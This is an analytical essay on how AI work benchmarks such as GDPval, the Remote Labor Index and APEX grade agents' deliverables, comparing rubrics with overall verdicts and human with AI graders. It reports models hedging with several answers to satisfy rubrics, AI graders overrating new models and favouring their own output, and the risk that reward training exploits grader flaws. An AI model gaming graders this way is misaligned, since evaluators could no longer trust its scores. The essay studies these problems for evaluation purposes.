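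The kind of work probably explains most of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model sort the briefs, and found that GDPval consists largely of research, writing and software, where models were already fairly strong. They also left content writing out of their own index because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding it was a sensible way to leave room for improvement, but it lowers the score by design. The 2.5% is therefore not an estimate of the share of remote work agents could do, which was presumably higher.

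Between 36% and 53% of the AI deliverables in the index were incomplete or had file problems, depending on how far those two groups overlap. Almost any grader would have failed them, whatever the standard. The rest were complete and opened properly, so the verdict on them depended more on how high the standard was.

Task length seems to matter less than one might expect. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a person, the 2026 models did no worse on the longer ones. The agents still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long coding jobs in minutes. The models tested in GDPval, however, scored lower on longer tasks, so length may matter more for office documents than for design.

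The effect of the graders is harder to isolate. The index's evaluators knew which deliverable came from the AI, and their training included a list of common AI failures. This may have helped them catch real defects, made them harsher on AI work than on a person's, or both. They also had less time than GDPval's graders and, in some cases, presumably less expertise. To separate these effects from the effect of the tasks, each team would have to grade the other's deliverables by its own method, and neither has published such an experiment.

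The gap was still there in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so a buyer who saw only one score would have had a very poor idea of what the model could do. The tests can also rank models differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, points out that Claude Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' GDPval-AA, although Fable's automation rate is about twice as high. He contrasts tests in which a judge rates the deliverable with more objective ones. But the automation rate also depends on people's judgement, so the difference in rankings is more likely to come from the work itself or from asking whether a deliverable is acceptable instead of which one is better.

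### Jobs that clients paid for

*Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* describes a test that Terzolo, Yi and colleagues at Upwork built from the company's records of fixed-price jobs in which real clients had accepted a deliverable. The average payment was between $35 and $250, and the first results covered only writing.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a later, larger version from the same group, with 322 jobs in eight categories, from translation to engineering. All the jobs are simple and well defined, with a single payment at the end. Highly rated freelancers turn each job post into a list of requirements and mark as critical the ones a deliverable must meet to be acceptable. Freelancers then check the agent's work against the list rather than against the work the client originally received, so *UpBench* is closer to a pure test of acceptance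 than the Remote Labor Index is. An agent can pass even if the freelancer who got the job did it better.

The payments show that somebody wanted each job done and how much they were willing to pay. They also show that a stranger could do the job well enough to satisfy the client, though not necessarily from the written post alone, because the two may have exchanged messages.

But the client paid for the freelancer's work and never saw the agent's. For privacy reasons, Yi and colleagues gave the experts who wrote the requirements neither the original deliverables nor the messages between client and freelancer. If a client asked for 1,000 words and later told the freelancer that 700 would be fine, the list may still require 1,000. The "critical" requirements are therefore an expert's guess at what the client would accept, as in the Remote Labor Index, but written down in advance.

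Both Upwork tests also use only jobs that ended well. Accepted deliverables can show that a certain quality was enough, but not how much worse the work could have been before the client refused it. Finding that threshold would require rejected work too. Even then, a client may pay for a disappointing translation because they don't think $35 is worth arguing over. Yi and colleagues also exclude hourly contracts, which removes many jobs in which clients work out what they want as they go.

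A more direct test would be to offer the agent's deliverable to the client who posted the job and see whether they pay. None of these tests does that, but the research group Epoch AI came closer by trying six models on its own work, so that the people who set the standard were the ones who needed the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This is compatible with an automation rate of 41.3%, since an employer may well expect more of its staff than a client expects of a freelancer hired for one job.

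## One overall verdict or a list of criteria

An expert can judge finished work by giving one overall verdict or by marking it against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the same file can pass by one method and fail by the other. GDPval's graders and the Remote Labor Index's evaluators give an overall verdict and explain it in writing. The freelancers who check work for *UpBench* use a rubric that experts wrote in advance.

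### The case for a list

Even an expert can easily overlook an omission. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives an example from a test of tax work. The client is an industrial silo-services company that assumes it operates only in Alabama, but its log of field crews records work in five states, which affects where it may owe tax. A neat return for Alabama alone would look complete unless the grader found the log among the client's files and realised what it meant. The expert who designed the assignment already knows about the log and can write a criterion requiring every grader to check for the other states.

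Other people can also check marks on a rubric. If a grader fails a deliverable for giving the wrong depreciation figure, anyone can check the figure in the file. If the criterion is wrong, its author can fix it and regrade every agent's work. Part of a verdict of "worse" is much harder to correct, because nobody knows how much each defect counted towards it.

### The case for an overall verdict

Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but gave them up after finding in preliminary evaluations that work could technically satisfy the items on a list and still fall below professional standards, particularly in fields such as design, where quality is hard to specify. Fable 5's engagement ring, for example, might have met every item on a list and still been unacceptable because of its crude prongs. A rubric could include a criterion about prongs, but only if its writer foresaw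 that an agent might get them wrong. A criterion such as "looks professionally made" would cover the prongs and everything else, but a grader applying it would be giving an overall verdict.

A grader who gives an overall verdict can also decide how much each fault matters. One wrong dose can ruin an otherwise excellent care plan, while ten small slips in a long report may not matter. The grader can reward good work that nobody expected, such as an agent's discovery of a duplicate payment that the task's author had missed. That discovery earns no credit under a rubric, and hiring more graders doesn't correct the omission because they all use the same list.

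The drawback of an overall verdict is that the reasons for it stay partly hidden. Written explanations help, but an evaluator who stops at the first fatal flaw may never mention other flaws.

### How Mercor builds its rubrics

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers, has built several rubric tests. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out a client's project, with one of them playing the client. They sent emails, built spreadsheets and wrote reports. Each project produced a "world" of 166 files on average.

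Experts then wrote tasks that an agent can do only by using those files. In one task, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the company's annual accounts. For each task, an expert also wrote a model answer and between one and ten true-or-false criteria, about four on average. The criteria cover only essential requirements, so an agent has to meet all of them to pass. An AI model marks each criterion separately.

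*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which Mercor built with the finance software company Ramp and released in July 2026, has longer rubrics, with an average of 13.7 equally weighted criteria per task. Every criterion had to make sense on its own, contain one fact or judgement, cover only what the prompt asked for, and concern the final answer rather than the steps that led to it. The files came from ten fictional companies that 42 accountants created, each at the end of a month when its books were due to close. The team planted contradictions in the files and kept a register of them.

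These rules make marking fairer, but they narrow what counts as good work. An agent gets no credit for a useful warning that the prompt didn't ask for. Rubrics work best when there is one defensible answer, and the team removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for more information. Using an overall verdict doesn't guarantee messier tasks, though. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI and found that the tasks in all three were well defined and relatively self-contained.

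Mercor's tests are also further from whole-deliverable grading than they first appear. Of the original 480 APEX-Agents tasks, 422 require a message and 58 require a new or edited file. Every answer in APEX-Accounting is a message. A true-or-false criterion is much easier to write for a ratio than for a board presentation.

The accounting tasks are unusually difficult by design. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidates and kept the companies whose tasks were hardest for three leading models, so the scores don't estimate how much of an accountant's job an agent can do. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the results, because low scores help advertise data that might improve models' performance. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's contractors help create the tasks it uses to grade models, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* advertises more than 50,000 expert-made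 tasks for developers to license.

### Turning marks into a score

Suppose a test has *N* tasks. Task *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* criteria, and the agent meets *m<sub>i</sub>* of them. There are two common ways to combine the marks:

$$\text{mean share of criteria} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i}{n_i} \qquad\qquad \text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } m_i = n_i}{N}$$

APEX-Accounting ranks agents by the mean share of criteria met, while APEX-Agents ranks them by completion rate. Benchek and colleagues report both measures for the accounting tasks, and the results look very different.

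| Model, July 2026 | Mean share of criteria | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 4.0% |

Opus 4.8 met about five percentage points more of the criteria than GLM-5.2 but completed hardly any more tasks, so a client who needs the books to balance would see little difference between them.

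The completion rates are higher than the pass rates on individual criteria would suggest. If an agent had a 56.4% chance of meeting each of 14 criteria, independently of the rest, it would complete only about one task in 3,000. Fable 5 completed nearly one in ten, partly because some lists are short and partly because mistakes cluster. An agent that picks the wrong account will fail every criterion that depends on it, so its failures are concentrated in fewer tasks.

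Partial credit can also make a useless answer look half good. In one task, a law firm closing its books for December wants to know whether it has recorded clients' costs correctly. It has booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense, but the money belonged in an account for costs paid on a client's behalf. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, missed this error and reported that the accounts needed no dollar adjustment. It still met 11 of the 24 criteria, or 45.8%, by correctly reporting several balances and finding a minor labelling mistake. The point of the task was to find the $23,500 error, so an accountant giving an overall verdict would almost certainly have rejected the answer.

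One remedy is to give important criteria more weight. Vals AI, a firm that tests AI models, weights each check in its tax rubrics from 1 to 3 and marks roughly 40% of the checks as required for a correct answer. As in an overall verdict, serious mistakes can then count for more than minor ones, but this only partly reproduces such a verdict because the rubric's author has to decide in advance which mistakes would be serious.

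The two scoring methods also make Mercor's current results easy to misread. According to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads APEX-Agents with a completion rate of 84.2%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads APEX-Accounting by meeting 71.5% of the criteria on average. The gap in completion rates is probably much wider than 13 points, since Mercor says that the best models fully complete only a small share of the accounting tasks on the first try.

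The best score on APEX-Agents in January 2026 was 24.0%. Mercor has since made the tasks clearer, which raised scores, and its *Benchmarking methodology* now lists 240 tasks, half the original number.

### Writing answers to suit the list

If a rubric checks only for correct content, an agent can satisfy it by giving several answers, as long as one of them is right. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mercor found models doing this in July and named it "scattergunning". For example, a model could calculate both a median and a mean and leave the client to choose, whereas a banker would pick one and build the valuation on it.

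Mercor audited its tasks to check that each had a single answer, told agents not to offer several answers in the hope that one was right, and changed the AI grader to give a hedged answer zero on that criterion. Even with that instruction, some older models' completion rates fell by more than 20% under the new grader. A person giving an overall verdict might have marked such answers down from the start, but the rubric at least let Mercor identify the problem precisely enough to fix it.

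A legal memo may contain everything on the list and also cite a case that doesn't exist. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, now gives no credit to a deliverable that meets every criterion but contains a serious fabrication, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. The rule covers any fabrication the graders catch, so nobody has to write a criterion for each one in advance.

### Using both methods

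Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (June 2026) describes a test that combines a rubric with broader comparisons. Agents work on 91 tasks from four business projects, each lasting several weeks. The source material includes more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. The deliverables include financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups.

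A rubric covers questions with a right answer, such as whether the agent used the correct evidence and found requirements hidden in the files. Graders then compare the deliverable with another model's, once on the quality of its analysis and once on its presentation. An attractive but wrong report can win on presentation without its appearance raising its rubric score.

The separate scores were informative. Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analysis at launch, while Opus 4.8 tied for first on presentation. Even Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, and no model met more than half the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks.

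Artificial Analysis also merges the three results into one Elo rating, which again hides the reasons. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,811, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Fable 5.2 with 1,781. A buyer can't tell from these ratings which model produces the most reliable figures.

### The deadline Anna didn't ask about

DAYJOB: Tax, which Surge AI released in October 2026, contains 50 assignments. A deliverable passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria on its rubric. Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%. Surge, like Mercor, sells expert-made data to AI developers, so it benefits when a test shows that models still lack professional judgement.

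In one case, Anna wants to sell the condo she moved out of in August 2024 and asks whether it would be better for tax to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both dates meet that requirement. But if the sale is delayed until the end of August 2027 or later, Anna could lose the tax break, because her last two years in the condo began in August 2022 and would no longer fall entirely within the five-year period.

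OpenAI's Astra correctly answered the question about the two dates but never mentioned the deadline in five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus found the deadline every time.

To see how different graders might treat Astra's answer, suppose the rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and the rest of the answer is perfect.

| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Rubric that doesn't mention the deadline | 20 out of 20 |
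| Rubric with the deadline as one criterion, 95% needed to pass | 19 out of 20, a pass |
| The same rubric, every criterion needed to pass | Fail |
| Overall verdict, compared with an adviser's memo that gives the deadline | Worse |
| Overall verdict, compared with a memo that omits it | Tie |
| Anna, if she sells on either date | Satisfied, and no money lost |
| Anna, if the sale slips past August 2027 | May owe tax on up to $250,000 of gain |

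With a 95% threshold, whether an answer can miss one criterion and still pass can depend on the length of the list. An answer that misses one of 20 equally weighted criteria scores exactly 95% and passes, but an answer that misses one of 19 scores 94.7% and fails. Adding a trivial formatting criterion that the answer meets could therefore turn a fail into a pass.

The overall verdict depends on whether the grader, or the person who wrote the reference memo, thought of the deadline. Astra's answer looks complete because it covers everything Anna asked. Anna would probably accept it, and if the sale goes to plan, she will never find out that anything was missing. If it doesn't, and she has the full $250,000 gain, she would owe $37,500 at a 15% tax rate.

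A rubric that lists the deadline as essential works best in this case, but only because an expert knew to include it. Once such a problem is known, adding it to the rubric is an easy way to make sure later graders check for it.

### Twelve accountants take the test

Rubrics also let graders mark people's work the same way as an agent's. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, describes how Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do four simplified tasks from APEX-Accounting. All were licensed, with about five and a half years of experience on average. They had to search a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

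The accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. Most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped the accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

If these accountants are the professionals in the candidate definition, Opus 5 is far beyond parity. Barton is more cautious. The task writers had designed the tasks to make AI models fail, with details that were easy to miss and errors that carried forward, so one overlooked number could ruin the score. They expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The tasks also rewarded careful searching and close attention to instructions, which models are good at, and the accountants had no colleagues to consult and no previous knowledge of the company. The accountants'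 score of 37% therefore doesn't mean that the accounts firms normally deliver are only 37% correct.

Other accountants did far better when Benchek and colleagues checked APEX-Accounting for faulty tasks. Independent experts did 20 of the full tasks from scratch, with only the prompt and the files. They agreed with the model answers on about 99% of the criteria, differing on just 3 of 276. The check didn't compare people with AI, and its tasks and working conditions may have differed from those in the study of junior accountants. Still, 37% and 99% are both results from qualified people doing this kind of work. A perfect agent would easily beat most of the junior accountants' tables but would usually only tie with the experts' answers.

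## How far graders agree, and whether a model can replace them

The candidate definition relies on experts' verdicts, so it matters whether a second expert would agree. GDPval reports 70.8% agreement between its graders, and the Remote Labor Index reports 94.4%. The two figures measure different things, and the lower one may well be the better result.

### Agreement between GDPval's experts

Patwardhan and colleagues turn each expert's blind verdict into a score *H*, which is 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If two experts give the same deliverable scores of *H<sub>1</sub>* and *H<sub>2</sub>*, then

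$$\text{agreement} = \text{average of } \left(1 - |H_1 - H_2|\right)$$

Two identical verdicts score 1, a preference and a tie score 0.5, and opposite preferences score 0. The team averages these scores over every pair of experts who graded the same deliverable, then over deliverables.

Two people who flip coins and never call a tie would agree 50% of the time. If they pick one of the three scores at random, three of the nine equally likely combinations are identical, four are half a point apart and two are opposite, so average agreement is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/9 = 5/9, or 55.6%. GDPval's experts averaged 70.8% agreement, which is 34% or 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, depending on which baseline is used.

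Statisticians often report that kind of fraction directly, for example as Cohen's kappa. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and similar statistics less suitable because the scores in their study are ordered, with a tie in the middle. But weighted kappa handles ordered scores by giving partial credit for near misses, and reporting it would have made the result easier to interpret.

Chance agreement also rises when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. If two experts each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time, they would agree on 78% of deliverables, leaving ties aside. For GPT-5, which won 39.0%, they would agree on 52%. The team found more agreement on weaker models, partly because their work is easier to tell from a person's, but some of that extra agreement would appear even if the experts were guessing at these rates.

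Some of the disagreement is reasonable. Two concierges, for example, may honestly differ over whether a booking manual needs larger screenshots or fewer pages.

### The Remote Labor Index's 94.4%

Mazeika and colleagues cite 94.4% agreement on the automation rate as a sign of high reliability, but the agents of October 2025 passed so rarely that graders could agree almost as often by rejecting nearly everything. Suppose two graders each accept 3% of projects, chosen independently at random. They would both reject 94.09% and both accept 0.09%, so they would agree on about 94.2%.

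This calculation assumes that 94.4% is the share of cases in which two graders gave the same pass-or-fail verdict. The paper's appendix gives no formula and doesn't specify whether the team compared pass-or-fail verdicts or all three ratings. Using all three would hardly change the agreement expected by chance, because both passing ratings were rare.

According to the appendix, the team revised the instructions and checked evaluators' work until agreement was at least 85% on a random subset of projects. The final instructions produced the published 94.4%. But 85% was an easy target, since two graders who each randomly accepted fewer than about 8% of projects would also have reached it.

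How much better than chance the evaluators did depends on how often each of them accepted a project. The table shows two possibilities.

| Share of projects each grader accepts | Agreement by chance | Share both accept, if agreement is 94.4% | Distance covered from chance to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 2.2% | 41% |

The published automation rates fit the second row better. A project needs two acceptances out of three to pass. If each pair of graders jointly accepts only 0.2% of projects, the three pairs can pass at most 0.6%. The six agents' automation rates averaged about 1.75%. So the evaluators probably did better than chance, if the projects behind the 94.4% were typical, but the 94.4% alone doesn't show this. The team's review of every passing verdict is more useful evidence of reliability.

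The same 94.4% agreement would be much more impressive for a recent agent such as Fable 5.2. Graders accepted 41.3% of its projects, so they would agree by chance only about 52% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

For the index's Elo rating, evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and may call the two equal. Two evaluators gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time (33% expected by chance) and preferred opposite deliverables 5.9% of the time (22% expected by chance). In the remaining 37.2% of cases, one evaluator had a preference and the other called the deliverables equal.

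If the 56.9% and the 37.2% both count pairs of evaluators, GDPval's formula gives an agreement rate of 75.5% (56.9% plus half of 37.2%). That is slightly above the 70.8% for GDPval's experts and well above the chance level of 55.6%. The 56.9% is much better evidence than the 94.4% that graders can see the same differences in quality, even though it is lower.

### What more graders can and can't fix

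Both tests collect several verdicts on each deliverable because individual graders make mistakes. Suppose grader *i* gives a deliverable the score

$$S_i = q + b + e_i$$

where *q* is its true quality, *b* is an error that all the graders share and *e<sub>i</sub>* is that grader's own error. The average over *n* graders is

$$\bar{S} = q + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

As *n* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, because some graders are too harsh and others too generous, and their errors cancel out. But *b* stays the same however many graders there are.

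GDPval's agreement figure gives a rough idea of how much averaging helps. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, nobody calls a tie, and each expert independently finds the right answer with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.708$$

and *p* is about 82%. The majority verdict of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time.

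The word "independently" is essential because graders can share an error. If the golf club's list of booking steps is out of date and no grader can find that out, they will all miss the same mistake. A shared error can even raise agreement, for example if every expert is swayed by neat formatting. High agreement therefore shows that graders are consistent, but they could all be wrong.

### OpenAI's automated grader

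Expert grading is slow and expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable for a task they hadn't graded before, which costs about $86 at median wages. OpenAI therefore trained an automated grader based on GPT-5 to compare deliverables as an expert would.

The automated grader's agreement with human experts was 65.7% by the same formula, about five points below the experts' agreement with each other. Chance accounts for at least 50 points of both figures, and above the chance level the automated grader achieved between two thirds and three quarters of the experts' agreement. In the simplified model above, it would find the right answer about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert, so it would make nearly 50% more mistakes than the expert.

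The automated grader agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own output. This is awkward for OpenAI, which most needs to know how good its newest models are. Running the grader repeatedly would average out random variation but would not remove any such preference.

The 65.7% also excludes 12 of the 220 published tasks, which the grader often couldn't handle. The grader has no internet access, can run only Python code, lacks some fonts and works poorly with sounds other than speech.

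An imperfect grader can still help an agent do better work. OpenAI had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts at a task, as one of several changes to the agent's prompt and tools. Human experts graded the results, so any mistakes in GPT-5's choices could only lower the score.

### A grader that more than doubled the scores

The Center for AI Safety built an agent to grade work automatically for the Remote Labor Index. It opens the AI's deliverable and the human professional's in real applications, inspects them as a client might, and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team set the agent's threshold so that it passed about as many projects in total across four earlier models as human evaluators had, then tested it on two new models.

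| Model | Human evaluators | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

Reporting only the agreement rate could easily have hidden this problem. The grader wrongly passed at least 28 of GPT-5.5's projects, but it could still have matched the human verdict on up to 88% of all 240. When few projects pass, a modest number of wrong passes can nearly triple the score.

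The automated grader ranked the models in much the same order as human evaluators did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings (1 would mean the same order). The Center for AI Safety concludes that the grader is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people in measuring absolute capability. Its use for tracking progress is limited, though, because it badly misjudged the size of the gaps between models. Human scores roughly doubled between the earlier models and the two new ones, while the automated scores rose about sixfold. Human evaluators also passed a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's, but the automated grader scored the two almost equally.

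Setting the threshold based on weak models' work may have caused some of this. Many early deliverables were incomplete or wouldn't open, which a grader can detect fairly easily. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so the verdict depends more on faults that take skill to find.

In one project, a client wanted photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that was supposed to be behind it was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D model and examine its geometry to discover this. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI graders fail at such checks because they are poor at using the same software that the AI workers struggle with. If so, an AI grader will tend to miss the faults that the agent leaves in its work.

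### GDPval-AA's panel of models

GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, doesn't use human graders. In its first version, one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared two models' deliverables for the same task and recorded a win, loss or tie, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis reported testing whether the grader favored its own work, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

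The current version, 2.1, has a panel of three graders, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis picks one of them to grade each comparison, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A grader that favours its own company's models would therefore affect only some of their comparisons, but no other grader would overrule it in those. Comparisons that involve audio or video always go to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

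The grader receives the brief, the input files and two deliverables labelled A and B. Artificial Analysis first converts documents into text and images, so the grader reads a spreadsheet's contents but doesn't operate it. This is probably adequate for a memo but riskier for a financial model, where an expert might change an assumption to see whether the totals update.

To anchor its Elo ratings, Artificial Analysis fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 and calculates the others relative to it. Version 2.1 also uses a method called Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable graders. In the method's usual form, if *p* is the probability that A's work is better according to the ratings, then

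$$P(\text{grader picks A}) = \eta\, p + (1-\eta)(1-p)$$

where *η* is the grader's quality. A perfect grader has an *η* of 1 and a coin-flipper has 0.5. If *η* is 0.9 and *p* is 95%, the grader picks A only 86% of the time. Without the correction, the two models would look closer together than they are.

However, the correction can't remove errors that the graders share. Artificial Analysis estimates *η* from past GDPval-AA verdicts, which all came from AI models. If every grader on the panel preferred longer reports, their verdicts would be consistent, and the method would treat that consistency as quality.

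In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points each way, so the order of these three is uncertain. Anthropic has a model on the grading panel, but Meta and Kimi's developer don't, so developers can evidently get a high rating without one. The margins account only for the limited number of comparisons, not for any preferences the graders share.

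### Mollick's objections

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about how people use AI, has criticised GDPval-AA at least twice. In April 2026, when a single Gemini 3.1 model did the grading, he argued that having it judge other models on public GDPval questions "tells us nothing" and that people should stop reporting the results. This account comes from an AI-generated article, gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), which also says he praised Artificial Analysis' transparency in general.

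In June he objected to version 2 because AI models were still the graders and it was unclear what Elo rating a human would have, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). He considered this a reason to be wary of the firm's Intelligence Index, a combined ranking in which GDPval-AA then had the largest weight.

OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts more often than chance, and the Center for AI Safety's grader ranked models much as people did. GDPval-AA's graders may well do the same, so "nothing" is too strong. But Mollick's complaint about the missing human rating is serious for anyone who wants to use the test to define helpfulness, since a rating of 1,866 doesn't show whether a professional would have done better.

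Artificial Analysis uses the same three-model panel for the pairwise comparisons in AA-Briefcase, its test of longer business projects, and says that a panel reduces bias towards any one family of models. In Harvey LAB-AA, its legal test, three models mark every criterion, and the firm found minimal self-preference among them. Using a panel addresses favouritism, but not mistakes that all three models make.

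Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from the Intelligence Index in version 5.0 and now reports it separately. It gives no reason in its methodology, so the change may be unrelated to Mollick's criticism.

### Training for work that models grade

If AI models grade the work, developers can train agents to do well with those graders, deliberately or not. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorkFactory*, describe how they created 112,686 practice assignments covering 612 occupations and trained small models on them. The process had four main steps:

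1. A DeepSeek model invented an assignment and worked backwards from the intended deliverable to the facts and files it would need.
2. A trial agent attempted the assignment and reported missing or contradictory information. Another agent repaired the files, and the team discarded assignments that remained impossible.
3. A larger model, GLM-5.3, completed the assignment.
4. The team trained a smaller model to imitate GLM-5.3's steps.

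For 95% of the assignments, the team checked only that GLM-5.3 hadn't got stuck repeating itself and had produced a file with enough content, not whether the deliverable was correct. For the longest 5%, they also compared GLM-5.3's deliverable with one from a weaker model and kept the assignment only if GLM-5.3 won within four attempts. The smaller model therefore also learned from GLM-5.3's wrong totals.

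Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, nevertheless rose from 879 to an estimated 1,565 on GDPval-AA v2.1, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,588 on the same scale. (The 1,748 that OpenAI reported in July was on version 2's scale.) The team screened for overlap with the test and found no reused tasks, so the improvement didn't come from having seen the questions.

Much of what the smaller model learned seems to be how to work through a task. The first 5,000 assignments accounted for 447 of the 686 points it gained, while going from 75,000 to about 110,000 added only 13. Its average number of turns per task rose from 25 before training to 86 afterwards, and the share of its code runs that failed fell from 16.0% to 6.3%. GLM-5.3 had also done 83% of the assignments in Stirrup, the software that Artificial Analysis uses to run GDPval-AA, so the smaller model had plenty of practice with the test's tools.

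These skills are useful because an agent that gives up early or can't save a file doesn't help its user. Other results suggest that the training taught more than persistence. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 assignments per version, Zeng and colleagues found that better planning and repair of the assignments raised the resulting model's rating from 1,245 to 1,326. The fully trained model also improved on three other tests of professional work, which the team ran in different software. Its score on one of them, JobBench, rose from 28.9 to 62.4.

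The team estimated the GDPval-AA ratings with a single grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, instead of the official panel. When they tested this method on ten models with official ratings, nine of the estimates were within 40 points of the official figure. This close agreement is reassuring about favouritism, but it also suggests that models from different companies grade similarly. If so, using a panel does little to remove the errors they share.

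Human experts could help show how much of the gain is real by comparing the trained model's deliverables with GPT-5.6 Sol's in a blind test. If the experts found a much wider gap than the automated graders did, the small model would have learned to produce work that AI graders overrate. The Center for AI Safety's results make this a realistic worry, since its grader overrated the newest models most.

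Zeng and colleagues trained their models by imitation and did not use a grader's verdicts as a reward. Training with those verdicts as a reward would make a model more likely to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Bai and colleagues' assistant had already begun to learn the quirks of the preference model that rewarded it, even though that model scored only single replies.

### Which scores still come from people

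The published scores for finished work now come from a mixture of human and automated graders.

| Score | Who graded the work |
|---|---|
| GDPval, first results (Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6%) | Experts from the occupation, grading blind |
| GDPval, later launch announcement (GPT-5.5, 84.9%) | OpenAI doesn't name the graders alongside the score |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 to July 2026 (Claude Fable 5, 15.8%) | Trained workers and subject experts |
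| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3%) | Anthropic's product page doesn't name them; probably Scale Labs' evaluators |
| *UpBench* | Experienced freelancers |
| GDPval-AA (Claude Opus 5.5, 1,866) | One of three AI models for each comparison |
| AA-Briefcase | AI models, for both the rubric and the comparisons |
| APEX-Agents | An AI model, one criterion at a time |

The candidate definition requires experts in the occupation to compare an agent's work with a professional's. Of the scores in the table, only GDPval's first results clearly meet that requirement, and they date from September 2025.

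## What experts miss in a finished piece of work

An expert can miss a defect by chance, as when an accountant skips the one cell with a wrong total. A second accountant will probably catch it. Nearly every grader will miss some other defects, for example because they are in a file that nobody opens. A grader blind spot is a kind of defect or merit that graders systematically miss, so that adding more graders does not reveal it. In the formula for graders' scores, blind spots are part of *b*, the error that all graders share.

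If each of *n* graders independently has a chance *d* of noticing a defect, then

$$P(\text{at least one notices}) = 1 - (1-d)^n$$

When *d*, each grader's chance of noticing the defect, is 60%, at least one of three graders will notice it 94% of the time. When *d* is 2%, the figure falls to 6%, and even with thirty graders, all of them would miss the defect more often than not.

### How many planted errors experts find

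Researchers estimate *d* by planting known errors in a document and counting how many the reviewers report. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers and sent them to 607 peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors on average, or 29%. They most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

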